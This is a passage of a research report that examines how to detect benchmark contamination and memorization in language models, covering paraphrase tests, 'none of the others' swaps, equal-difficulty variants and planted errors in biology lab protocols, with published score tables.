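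In this multiple-choice test, the small open model Olmo 3 7B relied mainly on the ending for 120 of the drugs (18%) and on the full name for 115 (18%). For another 384 (59%), the real name made no reliable difference compared with a made-up one. The model favoured the correct definition 87% of the time for drugs where it relied on the ending and 88% for those where it relied on the full name, so an ordinary score would not reveal which drugs it knew individually. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, reports in its summary *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) that the model relied more on the ending when a drug was rarer in its training data. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports a similar over-reliance on names when models identify the ingredients of Chinese drugs.

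Part of the drop in RABBITS could therefore come from losing the generic names' endings. A brand-name swap can't distinguish between reading a drug's class from its name, recalling a test item, and knowing the drug in detail. A tester could compare the drop for drugs whose generic endings reveal their class with the drop for drugs whose endings don't. If the drop came from memorized questions, it should be similar in both groups.

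Laboratory questions contain technical cues of the same kind. In an invented item, a student puts a gene for a green fluorescent protein into the *E. coli* strain DH5α, and the cells do not glow. The gene is controlled by a switch called the T7 promoter, which needs an enzyme that DH5α does not make. If a rewriter changes "DH5α" to "a standard laboratory strain", the item no longer has a clear answer, because another standard strain, BL21(DE3), does make the enzyme. If the rewriter writes "a strain meant for copying DNA, not for making protein", the item becomes much easier. Someone who does not work with these strains might take both versions for faithful paraphrases.

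### Rewording for models known to be contaminated

The best way to check whether rewording defeats memorization is to compare a model before and after it has seen the test. Sun, Wang and colleagues did this with ten open models and five public test sets in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025). They used three detection methods to select models that showed no sign of having seen the tests, then trained each model on the test items. They either mixed the items with 20,000 other examples or, in the heavier version, used the items alone for three passes.

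The team tried 16 ways of rewording items while keeping their meaning, and four ways of generating new questions from old ones. It judged each method on fidelity and resistance. Fidelity is the share of items on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewording. Resistance is the share of reworded items on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. An ideal method would score close to 100% on both. The table gives average results on MMLU after the heavier contamination.

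| Change to the items | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.2% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Options in a new order | 81.4% | 86.8% |
| Six edits combined | 68.6% | 88.9% |
| New questions that ask for analysis | 66.6% | 96.4% |

Contamination changed the result on 14.8% of the questions without rewording and on 14.1% with synonyms. A combination of six edits reduced the figure to 11.1%, but it also changed the clean model's result on nearly a third of the questions. These edits added background, changed the sentence structure and vocabulary, reworded the options, reordered them and added more wrong ones. None of the 16 rewordings gave a statistically reliable improvement in resistance to contamination on every test set to which it applied.

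Fidelity can be low even when a question has not become harder or easier. Reordering the options changes no words, yet it changed the clean models' results on 18.6% of the questions, probably because low-confidence answers can easily change. A paraphrase test on a model with an unknown training history therefore needs a clean model for comparison, to show how much rewording alone changes the results.

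Some of the rewrites introduced errors. One original question asked at what age a person can vote, and the correct answer was that it depends on the country. The combined edits added "in the United States", which made that answer incorrect. A model that repeated the old answer would have lost the point, whether it had memorized that answer or reasoned its way to it from the original question.

RepliQA, another of the five test sets, shows most directly that the effect of memorization survives paraphrasing. Its questions concern invented people, places and events, so a model can hardly know the answers unless it has trained on them. After the heavier contamination, the clean and contaminated models had different results on 40.3% of the original questions. They still differed on 31.2% when words were replaced with synonyms, so more than three quarters of the effect remained. Translating the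 questions into Chinese and back did not reduce the effect.

A model can still recall a memorized answer when a question is paraphrased, because training makes the answer more probable after the original question and after text that the model processes in a similar way. Replacing words with synonyms leaves the topic, names and numbers unchanged, so much of the original association remains. Singh found the same with programming tasks, where unique codes stayed in place after rewording.

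A bigger change can break the association. When Sun and colleagues left the RepliQA questions in Chinese, the two groups of models differed on only 4.1%. The same translation made almost no difference on MMLU, possibly because recognising a memorized answer among four options is easier than producing it. The lack of a drop after a paraphrase is therefore weak evidence about whether the model saw the item.

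### Reworded items in the training data

A paraphrase test also relies on the new wording being new to the model, but the training data may already contain other versions of the item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's open training data for such versions. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even when the two share little wording.

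They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. Software first found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model then judged whether each passage was a duplicate. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems.

Filters based on matching text missed nearly all of these duplicates. The team rebuilt the filters that several developers had described and applied them to the confirmed duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it filtered out a test's items while leaving most of the reworded versions in place.

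Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect on scores with MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning puzzles in story form that had no duplicates in the data they searched. They wrote four new versions of each puzzle in one half of the set. They mixed these into 10,000 training examples, so that each puzzle's versions were about as common as those of a typical MBPP task in the real data. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the puzzles than the same models trained without the new versions. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without them got worse during training.

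A paraphrase test could miss such a gain entirely, because the models had become better at MuSR puzzles in general, including ones with no duplicate in the training data. Scores on fresh puzzles written to the same pattern would rise too, which would shrink the gap between public and fresh items and make the estimate of m too low. The team suggests reporting a second test from the same field alongside the first, since a gain that appears on only one of them is probably narrow. Their comparison test for MuSR was poorly suited to this, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. Training on MBPP duplicates also raised the score on a second programming test from 55% to 67%, so those duplicates had taught the model something more widely useful.

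These results come from programming and logic, and the idea of a semantic duplicate is harder to apply to biology. Almost any textbook chapter on cells contains the answer to a question about which structure makes most of a cell's ATP, and learning from it is ordinary study. The idea fits better where the answer depends on a particular combination of details. A training example with a failed PCR, a working control and an annealing step set too hot would be a semantic duplicate of the tomato gene item, even if the gene came from a mouse.

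### Variants of equal difficulty

Another approach changes the correct answer, as any perturbation test does, but keeps the question equally hard. A model that works from the question should score about the same on both versions. Anthropic used such variants of CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had found that most of the test's question-and-answer pairs appeared in the model's training data.

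Staff edited 100 of the items by hand. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview and two competing models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, scored higher on the edited items than on the originals. *Section 6*, a set of notes on the card, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the variants. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to the model's CharXiv score.

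The result is evidence against heavy memorization, but 100 items are too few to rule out a moderate amount. If the two sets are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the true score on the variants could be 8 points lower than on the originals. With an original score of 83.2%, a drop of that size would mean, by the formula for m, that the models recalled about a third of the items. The margin is probably too wide, because each variant is paired with its original and the models may have answered each item several times.

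The comparison also depends on the variants being as hard as the originals. All three models did better on the variants, which could be chance, but the variants could also be slightly easier, which would hide some memorization.

Some questions cannot be edited this way. Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based largely on university material, in its training data. It could turn few of the questions into variants of similar difficulty, so it left the test out of the card. Its later cards show no regular use of the method. The CharXiv section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, gives scores for the original questions only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, does not list CharXiv among its tests of image understanding.

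The method would suit FigQA, a test that asks about figures from biology papers. The April card reports a score of 79.7% on it without tools but does not examine it closely for contamination. A tester could ask about a different bar or curve in the same figure, much as Anthropic did with CharXiv. Protocol questions are harder to edit because the size of a change affects how easy it is to notice. For example, an attachment step set 13 °C too high is a more obvious fault than one set 4 °C too high. An older model whose training ended before the test came out could help check that the original and edited versions are equally hard. It would not have memorized the answers, so it should score about the same on both if they are.

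## Removing the right answer: "none of the others"

Rewording a question leaves the right answer among the options, so a model that has memorized that answer can still pick it. A tester can also replace the correct option with "none of the others" and change nothing else. The remaining options are all wrong, so the new option is correct.

In the tomato gene item, "none of the others" replaces the correct answer, the overheated attachment step. The dead enzyme, the failed stain and the short copying step remain as options. A model that reasons can use the control band and the size markers to rule out all three and choose "none of the others". If a model only associates failed PCRs with certain explanations, it will look for a familiar one, such as the dead enzyme. If it picks one of these, the tester counts the wrong answer as a sign of memorization.

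Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, proposed the swap as a test for any subject. They argue that recall is no longer enough to answer correctly, because the new option has no connection to the question in words or meaning. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) credits Kadavath and colleagues with trying the swap earlier, in 2022, and reports that only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored above 48.5% on the altered questions.

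Recall can still help, however. A model that has memorized the words of the right answer can choose "none of the others" because those words are missing. If the new option takes the same position as the old one, a model that has memorized only the letter will also be right. A high score after the swap is therefore not proof of reasoning, and it is unclear how much a low score proves.

### Sixteen models on a public and a private exam

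Sánchez Salido and colleagues used two question sets, each in English and Spanish. One was MMLU, with a professional Spanish translation. The other was UNED-Access 2024, a private set of 1,003 university-entrance questions in 11 subjects, written in Spanish and translated into English. A script removed questions whose options already included phrases such as "all of the above", which left 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 UNED-Access questions for the swap. The table shows accuracy in English for five of the 16 models.

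| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, swapped | Private set, original | Private set, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

On average, the 16 models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU (35.6 percentage points) and 50% on the private set (32.3 percentage points).

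The ranking also changed. On the original MMLU questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second and DeepSeek-R1-70B came eighth, 14 points behind. After the swap, DeepSeek came second and Claude came fifth, 20 points behind. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek reasons better than its ordinary score implies. But the prompt asked for only the letter of the answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, while Claude had to answer immediately. Rejecting three options takes more steps than spotting the right one, so the swap favoured models that could work through those steps. DeepSeek also lost only 10% on the private English questions, the smallest loss in the study, but its original score there was oddly low, given that it got 77% on the Spanish originals of the same questions.

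Six of the models scored below 25% on the altered MMLU questions. Random guessing would score about 25%, so these models must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues plausibly suggest that they did so because "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom correct. A model can learn to avoid that option without having memorized any of the test's questions.

### Clinical questions with an expert check

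Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the swap to 100 questions from MedQA. A clinician confirmed that "none of the others" was now the correct answer for 68 of them, and the team dropped the rest. They then gave six models both versions of the 68 questions, this time prompting all of the models to reason step by step.

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, swapped | Drop in points |
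|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 33.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 |

The three middle rows have no single name because the paper's text and its table match the drops to the models differently.

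The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost 26 to 38. All six could write out their steps, so a requirement to answer immediately cannot explain this gap. Training a model to reason at length seems to make it better at rejecting wrong options.

The sample is small, and the result for DeepSeek-R1 is fragile. Bedi and colleagues report its net loss of six correct answers as statistically significant, but under the exact version of their test, that loss is significant at the 5% level only if none of the model's answers went from wrong to right. The printed confidence intervals also fit a set of 74 questions better than one of 68, so they may come from an earlier version of the set.

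The swapped version demands more of a model than the original. In the original, a model only needs to find the option that fits best, but after the swap it has to be sure that each remaining option is wrong. Bedi and colleagues are therefore not quite right to argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, and that a model that really reasons should keep its score.

### Items that the swap spoils

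The clinician rejected nearly a third of the altered questions, and the larger study had no such check. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for exam writers, warns against "none of the above" when the options are not absolutely true or false. The person answering then has to weigh each option against every possible answer not listed.

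*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a biology example from MMLU. The question asks what an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind is called, and the answer is a fetus. Once that option is replaced, "an embryo" is close enough for a sensible reader to choose it. The team used GPT-4o to judge which MMLU questions were suitable for the swap. On average it accepted 73% in science and technical subjects, and 50% to 57% in the other three subject groups. These shares are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 72% of a 200-question sample.

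If a third of the altered items have no clearly correct answer, a flawless reasoner could score as low as 67%. o3-mini's score of 65% on the altered MMLU questions may therefore be close to the best possible result.

The scores by subject fit this explanation. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report them as Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1:

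kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

o3-mini's kappa fell from 0.99 to 0.96 in high-school mathematics and from 0.76 to 0.10 in moral disputes. Both sets of questions are public, so contamination is unlikely to explain such different drops. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and see that it is missing, but in a moral dispute it has to judge how bad the remaining answers are.

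### People find it harder too

Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. Memorization is not a plausible explanation for that drop. The students lost 32% of their original score, and GPT-4o lost a similar 31% on MMLU, although the questions were different.

People seem to avoid "none of the above" even when they know the answer. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (Little, 2023) describes earlier research in which participants missed questions where it was the correct choice, although they could have answered those questions correctly without any options. In Little's own experiments, "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead. Participants in an online trivia test got 53% right with it and 56% without it, a difference well within chance.

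A model's score can change a lot even when its memory doesn't. When Tam and colleagues varied the wording of the new option, a small Llama model scored 32% with "none of the above" and 13% with "answer not found". They also trained Llama 3 8B on questions in this format. Its accuracy on the altered questions rose from 29% to 58%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. The training closed most of the gap between the two without any sign that the model knew more, so much of the original gap must have come from how it handled the new option. Part of the gain came from the model choosing that option more readily, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 55% on questions where "none of the above" was wrong.

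Another change of format lowers current models' scores by about as much. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, removed the options from 2,576 medical exam questions, and the average score of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A model that had memorized a question with its answer could still have recited the answer, so losing memorized answers is a poor explanation for the drop. Evidently the models could recognise many answers that they could not produce. In the swap, a model that cannot produce the right answer can detect its absence only by ruling out every remaining option, and it may fail at that on a question it has never seen.

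Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested for memorization more directly, by asking each model to reconstruct the hidden question from its options. Each model reconstructed and correctly answered only 7% to 25% of the questions, and correctly answered another 56% to 71% that it could not reconstruct. These figures give little support to the idea that most of the score comes from memorized questions, although a model may have seen a question that it cannot reconstruct.

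### Controls that separate format from memory

A drop after the swap could come from blocked recall or from the harder format. The two explanations predict different results in some further comparisons.

| Comparison | If blocked recall causes the drop | If the format causes it |
|---|---|---|
| People new to the questions answer the altered items | People lose little | People lose a similar amount |
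| The tester makes the same swap in never-published items | Models lose little | Models lose about as much as on public items |
| "None of the others" replaces a wrong option | Scores hold | Scores fall if the phrase is confusing, and hold if models simply avoid it |

Neither Sánchez Salido and colleagues nor Bedi and colleagues had people answer the altered items. Bedi and colleagues also used only public questions and never made "none of the others" a wrong option.

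Sánchez Salido and colleagues also made the swap in unpublished questions, which the models could not have memorized, and the result counts against their own interpretation. The models lost 32.3 points on these questions, compared with 35.6 on MMLU. If the two sets are otherwise alike, contamination explains about 3 of the 35.6 points. But they may not be, since they cover different subjects and some of the unpublished questions have three options instead of four.

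The team also expected accuracy to drop more in each set's original language, because a model is more likely to have seen the questions in that language. The paper's abstract reports this pattern, but the average drops were slightly larger in translation. On MMLU, the models lost 58.4% of their accuracy in Spanish and 56.8% in English. On the private set, they lost 50.2% in English and 49.8% in Spanish.

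Tam and colleagues tested "none of the above" as both a wrong option and the right one. Their 28 models averaged 73.8% on ordinary questions, 67.4% when the phrase replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. The presence of the phrase therefore lowers scores only modestly. The comparison cannot distinguish models that rely on remembered answers from models that just avoid the option, because both would produce these scores. It is still worth running, because otherwise a model that has learned to choose "none of the others" whenever it appears would get full marks.

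Replacing a wrong option with one that models ignore can even make a question easier. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised scores by 5 to 8 points on medical image questions asked without the image.

### Newer models and biology questions

On logic questions, the swap hardly affects recent models. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) applied the swap to 6,235 questions from exams such as the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest loss was 1.9 points, and two models improved slightly.

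Progress in the models is only part of the explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.8 points on the clinical questions but gained 0.7 points on these. A logic question usually contains everything needed to rule out an option, while a clinical question depends on outside knowledge and often on judgment. The models may also have seen these exams before, despite the small drop. A model that can work out the answer loses no points when the swap blocks recall, so the test can miss contamination completely.

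Liu and colleagues tested people on a harder rewrite, which turned the options into combined logical statements, but not on the swapped questions. Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 84% on the original questions and 79.5% on the rewritten ones. On hard questions, GPT-5.4 fell from 57% to 32%. The human scores make it much harder to blame the models' drop on unfair questions. The studies of the swap have no such human comparison.

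The best evidence for biology outside medicine is in the subject scores that Sánchez Salido and colleagues published. On MMLU's high-school biology questions in English, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.93 to 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.93 to 0.41. On the private biology questions, GPT-4o's kappa barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.95, while Claude's fell from 0.95 to 0.75. Contamination would produce this pattern, and the contrast between the two question sets is much sharper in biology than in the averages across all subjects.

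The private biology questions were also easier to answer by elimination, because most or all of them must have had three options, which left the models two to reject instead of three. One model's kappa on them was −0.45 after the swap, and with four options kappa cannot go below −0.33. The MMLU questions may also include more items like the one about the fetus, which no expert checked.

A fairer comparison would use public and unpublished questions of the same kind, with the same number of options. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 published and 50 new questions, all with four options. The study did not remove any right answers, but a tester could replace them with "none of the others" in both sets and have an expert discard any questions this spoiled.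 The drop in accuracy on the new questions would measure the effect of the format, and any extra drop on the published ones would point to memorization. With 50 questions in each set, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

Published uses of the swap on laboratory questions are hard to find. The swap should work for questions like the tomato gene one, where an observation in the question contradicts every wrong option. It would work badly for a question that asks for the most likely cause of a failed experiment. Without the control reaction, for example, nobody could rule out an inactive enzyme, and a careful biologist might reasonably choose that answer over "none of the others".

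## Planting errors in published protocols: ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench

A planted error is a mistake that a tester puts into a working laboratory protocol for a model to find. No public text contains the altered protocol until the test is published, so a model cannot recite the answer before then. But the original protocol is often public, and a model that has memorized it can look for the difference without reasoning about the experiment.

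ProtocolQA belongs to LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tests that the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024. Each question presents a published protocol with a step changed or removed and describes the disappointing result. The model picks the correction from a list of options. This makes grading easy but allows the usual shortcuts, since a model may choose an option simply because it would be good advice in any laboratory.

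*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProtocolQA2, a successor to ProtocolQA with 125 tasks that models answer in their own words. Experts start from a working protocol, taken from the sharing site protocols.io, a journal's methods section or their own unpublished work. They change something, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment must clearly fail. They then describe the failure and ask which error would cause it. The prompt limits the model to one error because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes, and a model that listed everything that might go wrong could include the right answer by luck.

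BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov released in 2024, also contains harmless changes. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a programming model, describes the task as finding the mistake that would make the experiment fail while ignoring changes that would not affect the outcome. The protocols cover 11 techniques, including PCR and DNA sequencing. Models answer in their own words, and another model grades the answers.

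### One fatal edit and two harmless ones

In an invented example, a published protocol cleans up DNA after a PCR. The tester makes three edits.

| Step | Published protocol | Test version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix 50 µL of PCR product with a salty binding buffer | Unchanged |
| 2 | Load the mixture onto a silica column and spin for 1 minute | Spin for 2 minutes |
| 3 | Wash the column with 80% ethanol and discard the liquid | Wash with water |
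| 4 | Spin the empty column for 2 minutes to dry it | Unchanged |
| 5 | Add 30 µL of water and spin the DNA into a clean tube | Add 40 µL of water |

The final tube contains almost no DNA. DNA sticks to silica when surrounded by plenty of salt or alcohol and comes off in water, so the new wash in step 3 carries the DNA into the waste. The longer spin does no damage, and the extra 10 µL only slightly dilutes the final solution.

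If step 3 were the only edit, a model that remembered the published text could identify it without knowing anything about silica. With the harmless edits, the same model finds three differences, and a random guess among them is right a third of the time. Memory still helps, especially in a long protocol. In a 30-step protocol, a model that remembers the original has three candidates to choose from instead of 30.

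A model could also reject the harmless edits on general grounds, because slightly longer spins and slightly larger volumes rarely ruin an experiment. A careful tester would therefore make the harmless edits look like the fatal one. For example, replacing the water in step 5 with a dilute Tris buffer is harmless, because DNA also comes off silica in that buffer, but replacing the ethanol in step 3 with it is fatal. To distinguish these edits, a model has to know what should happen to the DNA at each step.

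An expert also needs to check that the edits meant to be harmless are harmless. If the next experiment needs concentrated DNA, for example, 40 µL may be too much. A model that pointed this out would be marked wrong even though its objection was sensible.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, where human experts scored 79%, and 36% on BioLP-bench, where experts scored 38%. Ivanov has cautioned that the two groups of experts may not be comparable, because the LAB-Bench team used PhD-level scientists while Ivanov could afford only graduate students. A model that scores 38% on BioLP-bench has matched graduate students, and more experienced scientists might score higher.

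The table adds results for other models. The scores for xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking come from the *BioLP-Bench* and *ProtocolQA* pages on LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores.

| Test-taker | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older version | 48% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |
| Meta's Code World Model | 53% | 18% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 36% |
| Grok-4.1 Thinking | 79% | 37% |
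| Human experts | 79% | 38% |

Ivanov was troubled by the first two rows, where models with similar ProtocolQA scores differ by more than a factor of two on BioLP-bench. Two tests of the same ability should agree more closely. In the other rows, the scores on the two benchmarks agree quite well.

Scores are much lower on BioLP-bench than on ProtocolQA, and greater difficulty is enough to explain the drop. BioLP-bench has no answer options, and the experts' scores fell by about as much as o1-preview's, even though the experts are unlikely to have known the published protocols by heart. The harmless edits could also lower models' scores by making a remembered original less useful, but to measure that effect, a tester would have to give models the same protocols with and without the edits.

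Newer models have gained little on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) found that top scores had more than doubled over three years, but most of that rise came with o1-preview or earlier models. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% for Kimi-K3 and 80% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 108 public questions. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the scores don't distinguish these models from one another or from the human experts. Meta counts only 82 questions in the test, so different reports may not use the same questions.

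The human score on ProtocolQA also reflects some caution, because test-takers can decline questions. People answered 91% of the questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98%. Of the questions they answered, people got 87% right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 85%, so the model's small lead in the overall score comes from answering more often.

Scores on open-ended versions are harder to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from July 2026, reports 87.0% on a version of ProtocolQA in which the model must name the most important mistake. Laurent and colleagues found that accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model, across the task families the two share. The protocol questions in LABBench2 have longer texts, new errors and no answer options, so the drop does not show how much of the old score came from memory.

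Meta ran BioLP-bench on four open models released in 2025. They scored between 12.5% and 25.0%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest. Published scores for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find.

### Memory, odd values and consequences

A model could find a planted error by comparing the text with an original it remembers or, if it has web access, one it finds by search. It could also notice a value that would be wrong in any protocol. If step 3 of the DNA protocol called for ethanol at 300 °C, a model could object without following the experiment. Or the model could work out what each step does to the DNA and find the step that would make the experiment fail.

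Only the last of these is reasoning in the full sense, although noticing an odd value takes real knowledge and would be useful in a laboratory. An ordinary score does not separate the three, but a tester can do so by preparing several versions of each protocol and asking the model whether each version would work.

| Version of the protocol | Model compares with a remembered original | Model looks for odd values | Model works out the consequences |
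|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | No alarm | No alarm, unless the original has an unusual value | No alarm |
| Harmless edits only | False alarm | No alarm if the new values look normal | No alarm |
| Fatal edit with a normal-looking value | Finds the error | Misses it | Finds the error |
| The same kind of edit in a protocol the model cannot have seen | Misses it | Misses it | Finds the error |

The Tris wash edit makes the protocol fail but looks normal, because many DNA protocols use Tris buffer. Real models will mix the three approaches, so a tester should expect differences in rates rather than the clean pattern in the table.

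Another control is a perturbation test that keeps the protocol the same and changes only the reported result. Suppose the tester makes two fatal edits to the DNA protocol, reducing the PCR product in step 1 from 50 µL to 5 µL and removing step 4, the drying spin. One question asks why the protocol yields a tenth of the expected DNA, and the answer is the small starting volume. Another asks why the sample floats out of its slot when the student loads it onto a gel, and the answer is the missing spin, which leaves ethanol in the sample. Remembering the original protocol would reveal the same two edits for both questions, so the model still has to connect each symptom with its cause.

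Keeping questions private does not stop a model from remembering the published protocols they are based on. FutureHouse released about 80% of the LAB-Bench questions and kept the rest private. If a model scored the same on the public and private ProtocolQA questions, that would be evidence that it was not recalling the questions, but it could still have read the protocols behind both sets.

A test can rule out recall of its protocols only if they were never public. Some of the protocols in ProtocolQA2 were unpublished when the experts submitted them, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, a test made from procedures that are not available online. This protection is temporary for ProtocolQA2 because Laurent and colleagues put their dataset online, so later models may train on both the altered protocols and the answers.

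### False alarms on correct protocols

If every protocol in a test contains an error, a model is never penalized for assuming that something is wrong. In a laboratory, that assumption would waste a scientist's time on procedures that work. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, also called BioPRM, to check protocols step by step. Their test set includes 1,345 correct protocols alongside 1,304 with planted errors, all at most seven steps long.

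The table shows how often six of the checkers raised an alarm. The last column subtracts the false alarms from the detections, so a checker that cannot tell good protocols from bad ones gets zero.

| Checker | Alarms on flawed protocols | Alarms on correct protocols | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM, adapted from medicine | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 50.0% | 26 |
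| GPT-6 Luna | 75.2% | 42.8% | 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 35.2% | 38 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 50.6% | 9.5% | 41 |
| BioPRM | 79.6% | 9.4% | 70 |

If the test used only flawed protocols, Med-PRM would look almost perfect, although it flags nearly everything as flawed. Claude would score 25 points higher than Qwen, but Qwen is better at telling flawed protocols from correct ones.

The figures for the four general models are less precise than the size of the test set suggests. Their printed accuracy and error rates do not fit 2,649 protocols with this mix of correct and flawed ones, but exactly match samples of 192 to 265 protocols. If those were the real sample sizes, the margin of error on Claude's false alarm rate is about 9 points, which is still far too small to explain the gap between Claude and BioPRM.

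Some of the false alarms may have been justified. Many of the protocols came from an existing dataset, SciRecipe, and Shao and colleagues accepted its versions as correct without further manual review. Published protocols sometimes contain mistakes, and a short extract can look faulty because an earlier step is missing. The models were instructed to ignore omitted details but may not always have done so.

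A model can also correctly call a protocol flawed while objecting to a sound step and missing the planted error. When Shao and colleagues asked about each step separately, GPT-6 Luna flagged 57% of the faulty steps and 8.4% of the correct ones. At that rate, it would raise two or three false alarms on a 30-step protocol with no errors. Only 41% of the steps it flagged were faulty.

Claude's many false alarms suggest that it was not checking the text against a remembered original, since a model that recognised a published protocol as intact should not report an error in it. The evidence is limited because the team had rewritten each protocol as a list of actions, objects and settings, which may have made the source harder to recognise.

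BioPRM's low false-alarm rate is harder to interpret. It was trained on 22,423 protocols made the same way as the test set, which gave it practice with this style of error. The team also split the training and test data by the wording of the scientific question, without checking whether both contained protocols from the same source document. The training data may therefore have included the working version of some test protocols, and BioPRM could have compared the test protocols with those versions from memory.

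BioPRM did worst on missing prerequisites, where a step needs something that an earlier step has not provided, such as a sample that the protocol has already thrown away. It found and correctly labelled 49% of these errors. Its combined score for precision and detection was 60% on this type, compared with 85% on steps with the wrong operation. A wrong operation is often visible in the step itself, but detecting a missing prerequisite requires keeping track of the earlier steps. Training examples of missing prerequisites were also the scarcest, which may partly explain the lower score.

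### Planted and natural errors

A tester has to plant an error that will clearly ruin the experiment, and the mistakes people make on their own may look different. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested models on both kinds. Their system, LabCompiler, checks written protocols for faults and then turns them into instructions for laboratory robots and people. The team planted one error in each of 2,000 test protocols. It also collected 259 protocols with natural errors, written by student teams in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Experts identified and corrected these errors.

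For each protocol, a model had to identify which of four types of error it contained and then correct the error. Two other models scored the correction, giving 100 for a full correction and 50 for a partial one. The table shows the results of two strong models on the planted errors.

| Planted error | Claude Opus 5, type correct | Claude Opus 5, repair score | GPT-5.6 Sol, type correct | GPT-5.6 Sol, repair score |
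|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 78.4% | 38.9 | 79.6% | 39.0 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4% | 25.3 | 48.2% | 26.8 |
| Wrong value or reagent | 79.4% | 61.2 | 72.6% | 52.6 |
| Contradiction between steps | 54.4% | 56.2 | 48.4% | 55.3 |

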